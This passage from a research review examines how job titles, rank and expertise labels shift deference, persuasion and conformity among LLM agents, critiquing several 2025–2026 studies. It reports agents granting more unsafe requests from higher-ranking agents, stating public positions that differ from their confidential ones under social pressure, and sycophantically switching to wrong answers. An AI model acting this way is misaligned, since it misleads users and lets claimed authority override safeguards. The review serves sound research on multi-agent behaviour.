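Barkett's other evidence is the condition in which GPT-3.5-turbo was the senior. The labels did not reverse the hierarchy there, and Barkett takes this to mean that the models overrode a status assignment that conflicted with their real abilities. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo barely responds to its own label, which would produce this result with any partner. It moved in 77.6% of trials as the junior, 74.1% as the senior and 75.4% with no label. GPT-4.1-nano was already moving in nearly every disagreement,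 so it could not yield much more as the junior.

Barkett did not pair two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with one labelled senior and the other junior, which would be a good test. If both copies changed position about equally often, the failed reversal would reflect that model's insensitivity to the labels. If they clearly differed, it would be more plausible that something about the original partner had mattered.

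### Social cues and instructions

In a pilot study, Barkett used milder labels, giving the agents credentials and descriptions of expertise like those in experiments on people. The asymmetry was 6 points, with a p-value of .23, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time if the credentials had no effect. Barkett then rewrote the prompts to assign explicit roles and state whose "judgment takes precedence", and this version produced the 35-point asymmetry.

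Barkett infers that language models respond mainly to procedural instructions and much less to social signals. An agent may or may not use the information that its partner has a doctorate and 18 years of experience. But a statement that the partner's judgement deserves significant weight is in effect an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions. If Barkett is right, the experiment has less to do with status than its title suggests. In expectation states theory, people see a cue, infer from it who is more competent, and therefore yield. Here, an agent could yield by following the prompt, without inferring anything about competence.

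This is a plausible reading, and the contrast between 6 points and 35 is too large to put down to chance. But the pilot is weak evidence that credentials have no effect. A difference of 6 points with a p-value of .23 implies a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true asymmetry could be zero or as large as 16 points. The revision also introduced titles, places in a team and a rule about whose judgement counted all at once, and the introductions still listed the agents' credentials. To separate these effects, an experiment would need one condition with titles but no rule of precedence, and another with the rule but neutral names such as Agent A and Agent B.

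Something close to the second condition has been tested on a different kind of task. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes games in which agents draw on a shared resource and one of them, the king, moves last, sees everything and can take as much as it likes. The researchers reran one game under the same rules but with neutral names in place of "king" and "peasant". Behaviour hardly changed. With GPT-4o-mini, the resource still collapsed within about one round in all five runs, and the agent in the king's role took 98.3% of what was extracted. With GPT-4o, the resource still lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs, and that agent took 30.0%. However, five runs per model could not reveal a small effect of the names. Unlike Barkett's senior agent, which controlled nothing, the king also had power in the sense used earlier, because it had real control over the resource.

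*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), an earlier experiment of Barkett's, also varied formal authority. Two agents running on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, exchanged three rounds of messages about dividing research money between two company divisions. The experiment measured how often they escalated, meaning that they kept investing in a failing choice because of what had already gone into it. Peers who decided jointly escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one agent was a vice-president who decided alone and the other only gave advice. Organisational structure evidently affected the outcome, but the two arrangements differed in who had the right to decide as well as in rank, and the escalation rate does not show which agent gave way.

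Other findings suggest that models can respond to social cues even when a prompt doesn't tell them how to weigh them. Hu and Qu's expert panel swayed models more than numbered persons did, though largely because of how the prompt introduced the panel. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared advice attributed to friends, human experts and other language models, and found that the human experts had more influence than the other models. Barkett's pilot may have failed because of the particular credentials it used, because GPT-4.1-nano makes little use of credentials, or because the pilot was too small to detect a modest effect.

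Agents may not fully follow an expert even when explicitly told to defer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), researchers told teams of models which member was the expert, using prompts optimised to maximise deference, but the teams still performed substantially worse than that expert. This is compatible with Barkett's high deference rates, which don't measure how far an agent moves. An agent that moved halfway towards its expert partner's judgement would count as deferring but still end up with a compromise.

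### Rank unrelated to the task

Barkett's most general conclusion is that models lack the diffuse status transfer found in people, in which standing in one area brings influence in another. The sergeants' experiment tested this kind of transfer, but Barkett deliberately did not test it. The senior agent was an expert in the same task the agents had to do, which was sentiment analysis, or judging how positive or negative a text is.

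In expectation states theory, such a label is a specific characteristic directly relevant to the task. Barkett describes this as a stronger test because a relevant label should have more effect than an irrelevant one. That makes relevant labels a good choice for detecting whether there is any effect, but an experiment that uses only relevant labels cannot show what an irrelevant one would do.

Neither the failed reversal nor the pilot fills this gap. The reversal set a relevant label against a presumed difference in ability, neither of which is a diffuse characteristic, and the pilot used credentials that resembled an expert's. This design therefore doesn't support Barkett's reassurance that models do not automatically grant influence based on irrelevant rank. A suitable test would describe one copy of a model as a colonel and the other as a private, without mentioning film reviews or whose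 judgement counts, and compare this pair with two majors.

The template for the second phase also has a slot for the partner's gender, which is a diffuse characteristic. Barkett writes that the study avoided demographic manipulations, but the appendix leaves the slot blank, so readers cannot tell whether the senior and junior profiles had the same gender. If they did not, gender could explain part of the asymmetry.

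The deference is also harder to criticise because the role labels were relevant to the task. A trainee who gives weight to an expert's rating is behaving sensibly if the descriptions are true. In the identical pairs they were false, since both agents ran on the same model, but the junior had no way of knowing that. The experiment shows that the role labels changed which agent revised its rating, but not whether the revisions made the ratings better or worse. Comparing the ratings with the reviews' positive and negative labels could show that.

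### One review per pair, on two older models

Barkett describes the models as forming status hierarchies, but the prompts assigned the ranks and each pair did only one review together. The self-confirming cycle that sustains human hierarchies could not begin in a single exchange of numbers. The asymmetry might grow over repeated trials, or it might shrink if the senior's ratings turned out to be poor.

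Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026. This version of GPT-3.5-turbo dates from November 2023 and GPT-4.1-nano from April 2025. Barkett acknowledges that both come from the same company, whose training may make its models especially responsive to explicit authority.

More recent evidence suggests that the response to rank differs greatly between models. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, gave nine models an accounting task in which the documents supported one estimate. The partner in charge of the audit, a colleague at the same level as the person the model was assisting, or the client's finance chief then disputed that estimate without offering new evidence. Unlike Barkett, Wang also included a control message that only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

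Six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25% of trials when the partner, their superior, called them too low and in 19% when the colleague, a peer, did, compared with 4% in the control. They almost never lowered an estimate for either. Two open-weight models lowered their estimates much more often for the partner than for the colleague. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 38 trials when the partner called its estimate too high, but in only 4 of 38 when the colleague did. Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48 trials with the partner and 17 of 48 with the colleague.

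Wang's challengers were human, and an audit partner has the authority to direct and review the work, so we cannot attribute these gaps to status alone. They do show that some newer models are still sensitive to a superior, and they make it risky to generalise from GPT-4.1-nano to other models, or even between models in the same family. When the partner asked for a higher estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 yielded in 2% of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%.

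Another limitation is that the models may have already known about the experiment. Barkett thinks it almost certain that their training data included the 1972 article on the sergeants and much other writing about status, so the agents might be reproducing a documented finding. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised the same objection in 2025 to research on social conventions in groups of language models. The criticised researchers defended their conclusions in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but agreed that training-data contamination is an important problem for such studies.

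Barkett gives three reasons to think the results go beyond recall. First, the main effect was on the senior agent, which does not straightforwardly match the findings on people. But the sergeants' experiment did not establish which partner produced the effect in people. Second, there was variation across the 500 trials. But different reviews and some randomness in the models' output would produce variation even in models that had learned the general pattern from the literature. Third, Barkett says capability outweighed status, but the evidence for that is weak.

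Barkett's change of task offers better protection because the original article contains no film reviews, numerical ratings or sentiment experts, so a model could not copy the answers from it. The model could still have learned that juniors yield to seniors, from that article or from novels and office emails. The source of the behaviour matters little to someone building a multi-agent system, because the senior agent will resist correction either way. It matters much more for the claim that the behaviour emerged without anyone having described it to the model.

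No direct replication of Barkett's experiment appears to have been published. In the closest later test of assigned rank, Vijjini and colleagues used 14 pairs of job titles and six models, including GPT-5, and let the agents argue with each other in full conversations.

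## Do job titles change who persuades whom in conversation?

Job titles slightly change who persuades whom. In conversations that Vijjini and colleagues generated with six models, agents in higher-ranking jobs persuaded their partners 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than agents in lower-ranking jobs. Choi and colleagues gave one of two agents a title such as Judge or Mentor and conclude that agents with titles keep their positions while their partners adapt. Both results fit Barkett's finding that rank mainly affects the agent that holds it, but neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

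### Fourteen pairs of jobs

In a study published in the July 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Vijjini and colleagues chose 14 pairs of jobs in which one outranks the other, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, and head chef and sous chef. They took personas for each job from PersonaHub, a collection of more than 200,000 short character descriptions, and made about 10 persona pairs for each job pair. Three annotators looked at 50 of the persona pairs and on average saw a difference in status in 96.5% of them.

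The personas differ in more than rank. One judge is "seldom swayed by emotional arguments", and one assistant coach respects her superior's decisions. If such traits are more common at one rank than the other, they could produce a gap in persuasion even if the title had no effect. One of the "principals" was an assistant principal, probably because the researchers searched for the job's name in the first five words of each description.

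The job pairs also mix status with power. A principal can usually affect a teacher's career, and a justice decides the lawyer's case. The experiment with the sergeants removed the line of command between the two men, but most of these pairs imply one. Vijjini and colleagues describe their subject as power differences, so their results concern rank in an organisation rather than status alone.

### "We", "I" and matching styles

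Two of the study's four measures concern style. One is the pronoun effect, the tendency of higher-ranking speakers to use more words like "we" and "our" and fewer like "I" and "my". The researchers tested it in 576 conversations in which two agents worked together on a task, such as planning a history module for a school.

The effect was clearest in the GPT models. When GPT-4.1 was the lower-ranking speaker, 2.32% of its words were first-person singular, like "I", and 2.94% were first-person plural, like "we". When it was the higher-ranking speaker, the figures were 1.66% and 3.66%. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. In the two Llama models, the differences were in the same direction but smaller than 0.2 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-Med showed no significant difference.

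Language coordination means adapting one's style to a partner's. The researchers counted eight types of common words, such as articles, prepositions and quantifiers. Suppose personal pronouns make up 1% of the words when principals talk to principals and 4% when teachers talk to teachers. A principal talking to a teacher coordinates if her rate is closer to 4% than to 1%, and the teacher coordinates if his is closer to 1%. A speaker's score is the number of word types, out of eight, on which the speaker coordinates.

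Over 1,270 conversations, lower-ranking speakers scored slightly higher than higher-ranking ones with both Llama 3.1 8B (7.1 versus 6.7) and Llama 3.1 70B (7.1 versus 6.4), but neither difference was statistically significant. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* nevertheless reported that lower-status agents were more likely to coordinate.

The scores are hard to interpret. The GPT models scored about 4 at both ranks, which is what a speaker would score if each word rate were equally likely to fall on either side of the midpoint. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of 7.1 and 6.7 out of 8 mean that both speakers crossed the midpoint on at least 5.8 word types on average. The principals wrote more like teachers and the teachers more like principals, whereas speakers copying each other would be expected to meet somewhere in the middle.

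Mario Giulianelli, a computational linguist who did not work on the study, told Science News that mirroring a partner's words can help lower-status people influence others. He would like to know whether one agent could persuade another this way. Vijjini and colleagues measured coordination and persuasion in separate sets of conversations, so their results don't answer that question.

### Persuasion and unsafe requests

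To test persuasion, the researchers took the first two turns of existing dialogues, in which one speaker makes an argument and the other objects, and let the agents continue. In one opening, the persuader argues that space exploration has produced useful technology, and the partner replies that poverty and climate change are more pressing. The higher-ranking agent played the persuader in one condition, and the lower-ranking agent did in the other. Three pairs of jobs had no suitable topic, which left 11 pairs.

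In the compliance test, one agent made a request taken from a set of prompts that models should refuse, such as "Tell me a dirty joke." In both tests, GPT-5 read the conversation and judged the outcome.

| Model | Persuasion succeeded, lower-ranking persuader | Persuasion succeeded, higher-ranking persuader | Partner complied, lower-ranking requester | Partner complied, higher-ranking requester |
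|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Rank had the expected effect for every model and both outcomes. Compliance rose by 2.0 to 3.7 points when the requester ranked higher. These differences are small in absolute terms, but GPT-4.1 complied with about 60% more unsafe requests when they came from a superior.

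Most of these successes were partial. The judge model rated an agent as unconvinced, partly convinced or fully convinced, and the researchers counted the last two together as successes because doing so increased the judge's agreement with human annotators. With Llama 3.1 8B, higher-ranking persuaders fully convinced their partners in 8.1% of conversations and lower-ranking ones in 6.3%. This 1.8-point difference accounts for less than a third of the model's 6.1-point gap.

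It is also unclear how much chance contributed, because the number of conversations is uncertain. The paper describes 10 for each of 11 pairs of jobs, or 110 per condition, which would make a gap of 6 points about one standard error. But there were probably more, since 110 conversations can't give the reported success rate of 20.5% (22 successes make 20.0% and 23 make 20.9%). If each pair of personas had 10 conversations, there were about 1,100 per condition, and the gaps of around 6 points would be at least three standard errors. Even then, the gaps for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5 could be due to chance. The agreement among all six models is some reassurance, although they used the same personas and openings.

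#### Whose rank matters?

A more serious limitation is that the persuasion test has no pairs of equal rank. Swapping the roles changes the rank of both the persuader and the listener. If P(high → low) is the rate at which higher-ranking agents persuade lower-ranking ones, the measured gap has two parts:

P(high → low) − P(low → high) = [P(high → low) − P(low → low)] + [P(low → low) − P(low → high)]

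The first bracket is what a persuader gains from high rank when the listener is junior. The second is how much harder a senior listener is to persuade than a junior one. Suppose principals persuade teachers 26% of the time and teachers persuade principals 20% of the time. If teachers persuade other teachers 20% of the time, the whole six-point gap comes from the persuader's rank. If teachers persuade other teachers 26% of the time, the whole gap comes from the principals' resistance.

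Vijjini and colleagues describe their result as authority bias, but it could equally arise because junior personas are easier for anyone to persuade. They had already generated conversations between two principals and between two teachers to measure coordination, so they could easily have included such pairs in the persuasion test to help separate the two explanations. The same problem affects compliance, since a junior persona may be more willing to grant an unsafe request from anyone.

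The messages also differed between the two conditions. Only the first two turns were fixed, and after that a senior agent could argue differently from a junior one. In one of the study's examples, an agent playing a judge asks a lawyer why a neighbour named Kristen is so annoying. The lawyer describes a dispute over noise, but the judge keeps rejecting the answers as too vague until the lawyer speculates about Kristen's taste in hip-hop. The lawyer may have given way because of the judge's rank or because the judge kept asking. If agents playing superiors press harder, compliance would rise even if their partners ignored rank.

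In a 2026 PsyPost article, *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, Dolan infers from these results that safeguards could weaken if a user claims to be a judge or a doctor. That may be true, but the experiment involved no human users and had no condition in which neither agent outranked the other.

#### Persuaded, or only polite?

A transcript shows a judge model only what an agent is willing to write to its partner. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) gave two agents roles such as senior academic and junior researcher and had them discuss a decision, like whether to submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent stated its position once in confidence and once to its partner.

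When the prompt assigned only roles, the confidential and public positions of the agent under study differed in about 3% of turns. When the prompt also gave the agent a reason to please its partner, such as a past favour or a future evaluation, they differed in roughly 40%. The rate under this pressure varied widely among the ten models. It was 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and above 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

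Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential answer as what the model writes for a different audience, not as its real belief. Their result still suggests that job titles alone seldom make agents agree in public while disagreeing in private. Dependence on the partner, which is closer to power than to status, does so much more often. The personas that Vijjini and colleagues used specify a job and a background, so perhaps most of the persuaded agents would have given the same answer in confidence. A confidential question at the end of each conversation could have confirmed this.

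### Later turns, larger models and instructions

Vijjini and colleagues had their judge assess the conversations after 5, 10 and 15 turns. Persuasion became slightly less common over time, and they conclude that status has the most influence in the first few exchanges. But the gap in success between higher-ranking and lower-ranking persuaders hardly changed between turn 5 and turn 15, going from 6.1 points to 5.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.9 to 5.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 2.9 to 2.8 for GPT-5. For Llama 3.1 8B, higher-ranking persuaders were 30% more successful than lower-ranking ones at both points, so the relative gap did not shrink. The gap in compliance stayed within 0.2 points for all three models.

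The researchers also report that larger models show less authority bias. Size here means the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion and Llama 3.1 70B about 70 billion. The persuasion gap fell from 6.1 points to 1.6 between these two models, from 4.7 to 1.8 between Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, and from 4.1 to 3.3 between Mistral 7B and 24B.

Some figures differ between the paper's tables, which weakens the evidence that larger models are less affected by rank. The breakdown by turn gives Llama 3.1 70B a persuasion gap of 5.2 to 5.6 points, close to that of the 8B model. It also gives GPT-4.1 a gap of 5.9 to 6.4 points, compared with 3.7 in the main results. The compliance gap for Llama 3.1 70B is 2.1 points in the main results, slightly more than the 8B model's, but 1.1 in the comparison by size. Some of these discrepancies may be copying errors,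 and others may come from separate runs. Until they are resolved, the evidence rests mainly on the Qwen and Mistral pairs, and Qwen 2.5 7B has inconsistent figures too.

#### Telling a model not to be biased

In another test, the system prompt defined authority bias and told the agent to aim for a "High", "Low" or "No" degree of it. Each cell below gives the success rate of lower-ranking persuaders first, then that of higher-ranking ones.

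| Model | No instruction | "High" | "Low" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% / 26.6% | 19.8% / 25.9% | 17.3% / 22.4% | 15.8% / 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% / 30.9% | 24.1% / 29.7% | 21.0% / 26.3% | 19.4% / 23.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% / 18.2% | 15.5% / 18.0% | 5.4% / 6.9% | 1.6% / 1.8% |

Vijjini and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the most controllable of these models, since its gap fell from 2.5 points to 0.2. But the gap shrank because GPT-5 became almost impossible to persuade, whoever was talking. An unbiased agent would still change its mind when a colleague of any rank made a good argument. The instruction apparently made GPT-5 reject arguments in general, which would make it a poor member of a team.

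The two smaller models also became harder to persuade, by 5 to 7 points, so Dolan is wrong to report that open models failed to adjust. But they adjusted in the same unhelpful way. Llama 3.1 8B's higher-ranking persuaders succeeded 30% more often than its lower-ranking ones without an instruction and 31% more often with an instruction to show no bias. An instruction to show high bias did not widen the gap in any of the three models, which also suggests that the instruction did not change how the models responded to rank.

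A general instruction to refuse is more useful against unsafe requests. When the prompt asked GPT-5 not to comply with harmful requests, its compliance fell from 5.2% to 0.2% for requests from lower-ranking agents and from 7.4% to 0.3% for those from higher-ranking ones. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 5.3% of requests from lower-ranking agents and 6.8% from higher-ranking ones.

#### Before and after preference training

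Language models are first trained on a very large body of text (pretraining). Developers then usually train them on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of answers in which one is better (preference training). Vijjini and colleagues compared models that had only the supervised stage with related models that also had the preference stage. The persuasion gap was 3.4 and 3.8 points for two versions of Mistral 7B, and 2.7 and 2.9 points for two versions of OLMo 32B. The researchers found no significant differences in compliance either, and concluded that both effects arise mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself.

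The comparison indicates only that preference training added little to the effect. Both versions of each model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which could have produced all of it. Testing the pretrained model before any fine-tuning would be more informative, although such a model follows persona instructions poorly and would need the scene written as a script for it to continue. Vijjini told Science News that models are "simply copying" the dynamics of real conversations. This is plausible, but his experiment does not trace the behaviour to any particular training text.

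### Nine titles of three kinds

Choi and colleagues avoided some of these problems. Their agents compared two texts and, after every turn, gave each a score out of 10 that was kept out of the conversation. The agents therefore had less reason to adjust their verdicts to please a partner, and the researchers didn't need a judge model to infer whether one agent had persuaded the other.

The titles represent three of the sources of social power in a 1959 theory by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. Judge, Foreman and Management represent legitimate power, which comes from a formal position. Supervisor, Leader and Mentor represent referent power, which comes from personal respect and the wish to be like someone. Specialist, Expert and Attorney represent expert power, which comes from special knowledge. The boundaries are debatable, since a supervisor surely holds a formal position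 as much as a foreman does.

The ordinary agent, called General Public, spoke first. Choi and colleagues report that expert and referent titles influenced it more than titles of formal office did. The table shows the average rise in agreement with the titled agent between turns 1 and 4, calculated from their results for each title. FairEval contains 80 pairs of texts and Topical-Chat contains 60.

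| Kind of title | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal office | 1.6 points | 10.0 points | 10.4 points | 10.6 points |
| Referent | 8.4 points | 18.3 points | 11.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Expert | 7.9 points | 14.4 points | 10.4 points | 8.3 points |

GPT-4o's results fit the researchers' conclusion on both datasets, but DeepSeek R1's do not fit it well. With DeepSeek R1, expert titles did no better than formal offices on FairEval and had the smallest rise on Topical-Chat. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the ordinary agent ended up agreeing with the expert on every Topical-Chat pair under all three expert titles, so agreement could not have risen further.

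The Judge accounts for much of the low figure for formal office with GPT-4o on FairEval. Agreement with the Judge fell slightly, from 86.3% to 85.0%. In 8 or 9 of the 80 cases, the Judge scored both texts equally, and the ordinary agent did not adopt the tie. When the Judge did choose a text, the ordinary agent had chosen the same one 95.8% of the time before the Judge spoke, which left the Judge almost no room to influence it.

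With ties excluded, the ordinary agent agreed with its partner on 93% to 100% of the remaining FairEval pairs by turn 4 for all nine titles. The kinds of title then differ mainly in how much the agents disagreed at the start. Choi and colleagues find more pronounced differences between roles when ties are excluded because they measure the rise in agreement, which is necessarily small when agreement starts near 100%. A fair ranking of the titles would require each to start with the same number of disagreements.

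### Changing only the label

In Choi and colleagues' second experiment, which used relabelled conversations, the second agent's prompt differed from an ordinary agent's only in the job title. It kept a sentence about being interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation. This is a much lighter intervention than Barkett's prompts about whose judgement should take precedence.

With GPT-4o on FairEval, the two agents' first verdicts agreed in 91.3% of cases when both were ordinary agents and in 53.8% when the second was labelled a Judge. The first agent gives its verdict before the second one speaks, so the difference must come from the second agent, apparently because of a single word in its prompt.

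Ties account for most of this fall. The relabelled Judge scored the two texts equally in 31 of the 80 cases, which included 28 of the 37 disagreements. In the 49 cases where it chose a text, it agreed with the first agent 40 times, or 81.6%. For the other eight titles, this rate ranged from 83.9% to 91.7%. These figures are not exactly comparable with the ordinary pair's 91.3%, which includes any ties the ordinary agents gave, but they suggest that titles reduced agreement, apart from ties, by at most 10 points. Titles had a similarly modest effect on DeepSeek R1, which seldom gave ties.

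The Judge is also unusual. When an agent labelled Judge wrote its own messages in the first experiment, its verdicts matched the ordinary agent's 86.3% of the time. Agreement fell to 53.8% only when it had to give a verdict after a message written by an ordinary agent. The Specialist's rates were similar in the two experiments, at 63.8% and 61.3%. Quoting only the fall from 91.3% to 53.8% therefore exaggerates the effect of titles.

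### Do title-holders hold firm?

Choi and colleagues believe that agents with titles stick to their opinions and that ordinary agents will agree with anyone. If so, ordinary agents end up agreeing with an authority without deferring to it in particular.

The claim about ordinary agents has good support. Untitled GPT-4o agents resolved nearly all their disagreements on FairEval, and untitled DeepSeek R1 agents also moved closer together on both sets of texts. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) describes similar behaviour in 362 debates between agents running on a small Llama model. Nobody told these agents to seek agreement, but their final positions were mostly alike, and more so after seven rounds than after three.

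*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the authority behind a norm presented to agents, from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from senior management. Average conformity across eight models was between 80% and 88% at every level and did not rise with authority. In that setting, agents seem to have responded to the norm regardless of who was behind it.

Some of this flexibility may have nothing to do with the partner, because agents also revise their answers when they think again alone. Neither Vijjini and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues have a condition to measure this. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) includes one, in which agents went through the same number of rounds either with or without their peers' responses. When an agent changed its answer, the researchers checked which answer it had favoured before writing any new reasoning.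 Qwen3.5-9B already favoured the new answer in 65.4% of the changes it made after reading peers and 22.3% of those it made alone. Many changes in a debate are therefore fast reactions to what a peer wrote, and the reasoning the agent writes afterwards cannot have caused them. Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's stated track record affected answers more than its professional status did.

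There is less evidence that title-holders hold firm. Choi and colleagues used the titled agent's verdict only from turn 2, so their results do not show whether it changed its mind later. They also did not ask for its verdict before it had read the first agent's message. An agent labelled Judge may disagree because it evaluates texts differently, rather than because it resists the other agent's opinion. For instance, it may try harder to be impartial, which would also explain the ties. To test this, the researchers could ask the relabelled agent for a verdict with no conversation in its prompt. If it disagreed with the first agent just as often, the label would have changed how it evaluates texts rather than how easily it is persuaded.

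Barkett measured resistance more directly, by letting agents revise their ratings after seeing their partner's. The senior label lowered GPT-4.1-nano's deference rate by about 18 points when it was paired with an identical copy and by about 39 in the mixed pairs. Because the experiment included an equal-status condition, these drops can be attributed to the senior agent, which isn't possible in either of the conversation studies. Barkett suggests that high status may make an agent more confident in its first judgement or less willing to revise it.

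Barkett's agents did revise less, but their prompts came close to instructing them to. Choi and colleagues used a bare title but did not observe whether its holder would revise. Vijjini and colleagues' results could arise whether or not senior listeners were harder to persuade. Together, the studies make it likely that rank affects the agent that holds it at least as much as it affects that agent's partner. An experiment that used bare titles and fixed messages, and recorded both agents' verdicts before and after the exchange, would be a much better test than any of these studies.

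Rank does not make agents independent, even if it makes them less willing to revise. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight recent models decide whether a conference should accept a research paper. An area chair agent read the paper and four reviews and made a recommendation, and a more senior program chair agent made the final decision. In the main test, three vague reviews contradicted the real conference's decision and one detailed review supported it.

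The program chairs sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. They would have made some of these decisions anyway. Seeing the reviews raised the rate by an average of 17 points over what the same models decided from the paper alone, with an increase of 47 points for GLM-5.3 and none for Claude Opus 5. The program chair also went along with its area chair in 933 of 944 cases. When Xie and colleagues told the agents to decide independently and not to count votes, the rate of siding with the majority fell to 28%, no higher than when the models saw only the paper.

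These senior agents had to use what their subordinates wrote, and nobody had asked them for an opinion first, whereas Barkett's senior agent had already given a rating before it saw its partner's. High rank may therefore lead an agent to defend an answer it has already given, but do little to stop it from adopting its subordinates' view when it has none of its own.

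## Do models give more weight to experts, humans and stronger models?

Models adopt an answer more readily when the prompt attributes it to experts, even if the answer is wrong. Attributing it to humans does not have this effect by itself. There is little direct evidence on how models respond when they learn that their partner is more capable. Most of the experiments put a ready-made answer in the prompt and change only the description of its source.

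### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 900 yes-or-no questions: 300 about a short passage, 300 that needed several steps of reasoning and 300 moral judgements. Each model answered every question alone and, in separate prompts, after a sentence reporting that one, three, five or nine sources had all given the same answer. The sources were friends, domain experts or other language models. The reported answer was right half the time for every type of source, but the models could not know this.

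| Task | Wrong with no source | Wrong after nine other models gave the wrong answer | Wrong after nine experts gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step questions | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgements | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

The first column of figures gives the range across the four models. It matters because a model that "follows" a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question may already have been wrong. On the passage questions, nine other models raised the error rate by about 5 points, while nine experts raised it by about 25. Friends had almost the same effect as other models, differing by no more than 2 points on any task.

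Sources can shift a model's probabilities without changing its final answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the passage questions. When nine sources gave a wrong answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by an average of 7.97 if the sources were labelled as experts, 3.70 if they were labelled as other models and 2.31 if they were labelled as friends. If the model initially put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the wrong answer, the average shift for experts would make that answer a 3 to 1 favourite, changing the model's answer. The shifts for other models and friends would leave the odds at about 25 to 1 and 100 to 1 against, so the model would keep its original answer.

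In a second experiment, models saw conflicting answers from another language model and from either a friend or a domain expert, with each source right equally often. Models kept the answer they had given alone in roughly 87% to 96% of trials. When they did change it, they switched to the expert's answer in 91% of cases on the passage questions, 95% on the multi-step questions and 81% on the moral judgements. With a friend instead of an expert, the figures were only 40%, 38% and 28%, so they sided with the other language model more often than with the friend.

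The researchers conclude that human experts matter more than other models. However, the friend was also human but had less influence than the model, and the prompts said only "a domain expert", without specifying a human. The effect therefore seems to come from expertise. Testing an expert language model, such as one built for medical diagnosis, would show whether being human adds to the effect.

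### When the model is unsure

The expert label had its largest effect on the moral judgements, which the models also found hardest. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, examined the role of uncertainty directly, with seven models and questions on medicine, economics and business. They first had each model answer the same question 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers:

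*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of attempts in which the model chose answer *a*. *H* is 0 if the model always chooses the same answer and 1 if it divides its choices equally between two answers.

The model then chose from four options, and the researchers followed up with a fifth that was always wrong. A neutral prompt presented it as an alternative to consider, an assertive prompt as the user's own belief, and a third prompt attributed it to "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists".

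Even the neutral prompt changed many answers. On the economics questions, the models switched to the new option an average of 10.1% of the time when *H* was 0 and 37.6% of the time when it was above 0. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. Guo and colleagues call switches at *H* = 0 "pure sycophancy", but the neutral prompt expresses no opinion that a model could agree with to please someone. Hu and Qu found that an answer without a speaker was enough to change a model's answer, which suggests a simpler explanation: seeing another answer can be enough to cause a switch.

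Models generally switched answers more often with the assertive prompt than with the neutral one, and more often still with the expert label. On the economics questions, the expert label made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more often even when they had been certain. With GPT-5.4, it changed only how steeply switching rose with uncertainty. Guo and colleagues plot fitted curves for these comparisons, so their paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

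They describe the effect as deference to the user's expertise, but the prompt reports a third person's opinion. It also includes the detail that the expert "just reviewed this question", and the other two prompts include no such detail about anyone. Part of the increase may come from that detail, because an expert who has looked at the question is a better source than one whose opinion might be a guess. A user who had just reviewed the question might also have been more persuasive.

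### Humans, machines and the model's own group

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compared models' deference to humans and to machines without mentioning expertise. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, using only questions that each model had answered correctly alone. The model then saw seven scripted peers all give the same wrong answer. When the peers were unlabelled, the models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials.

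In one condition, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant in a study with both AI and human participants. The model adopted the wrong option in 17.4% of trials when its peers were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human. Humans without credentials thus had less influence than AI assistants, which agrees with the result for friends. The rate for human peers is close to the rate for unlabelled peers, perhaps because models treat unlabelled participants in a study as human.

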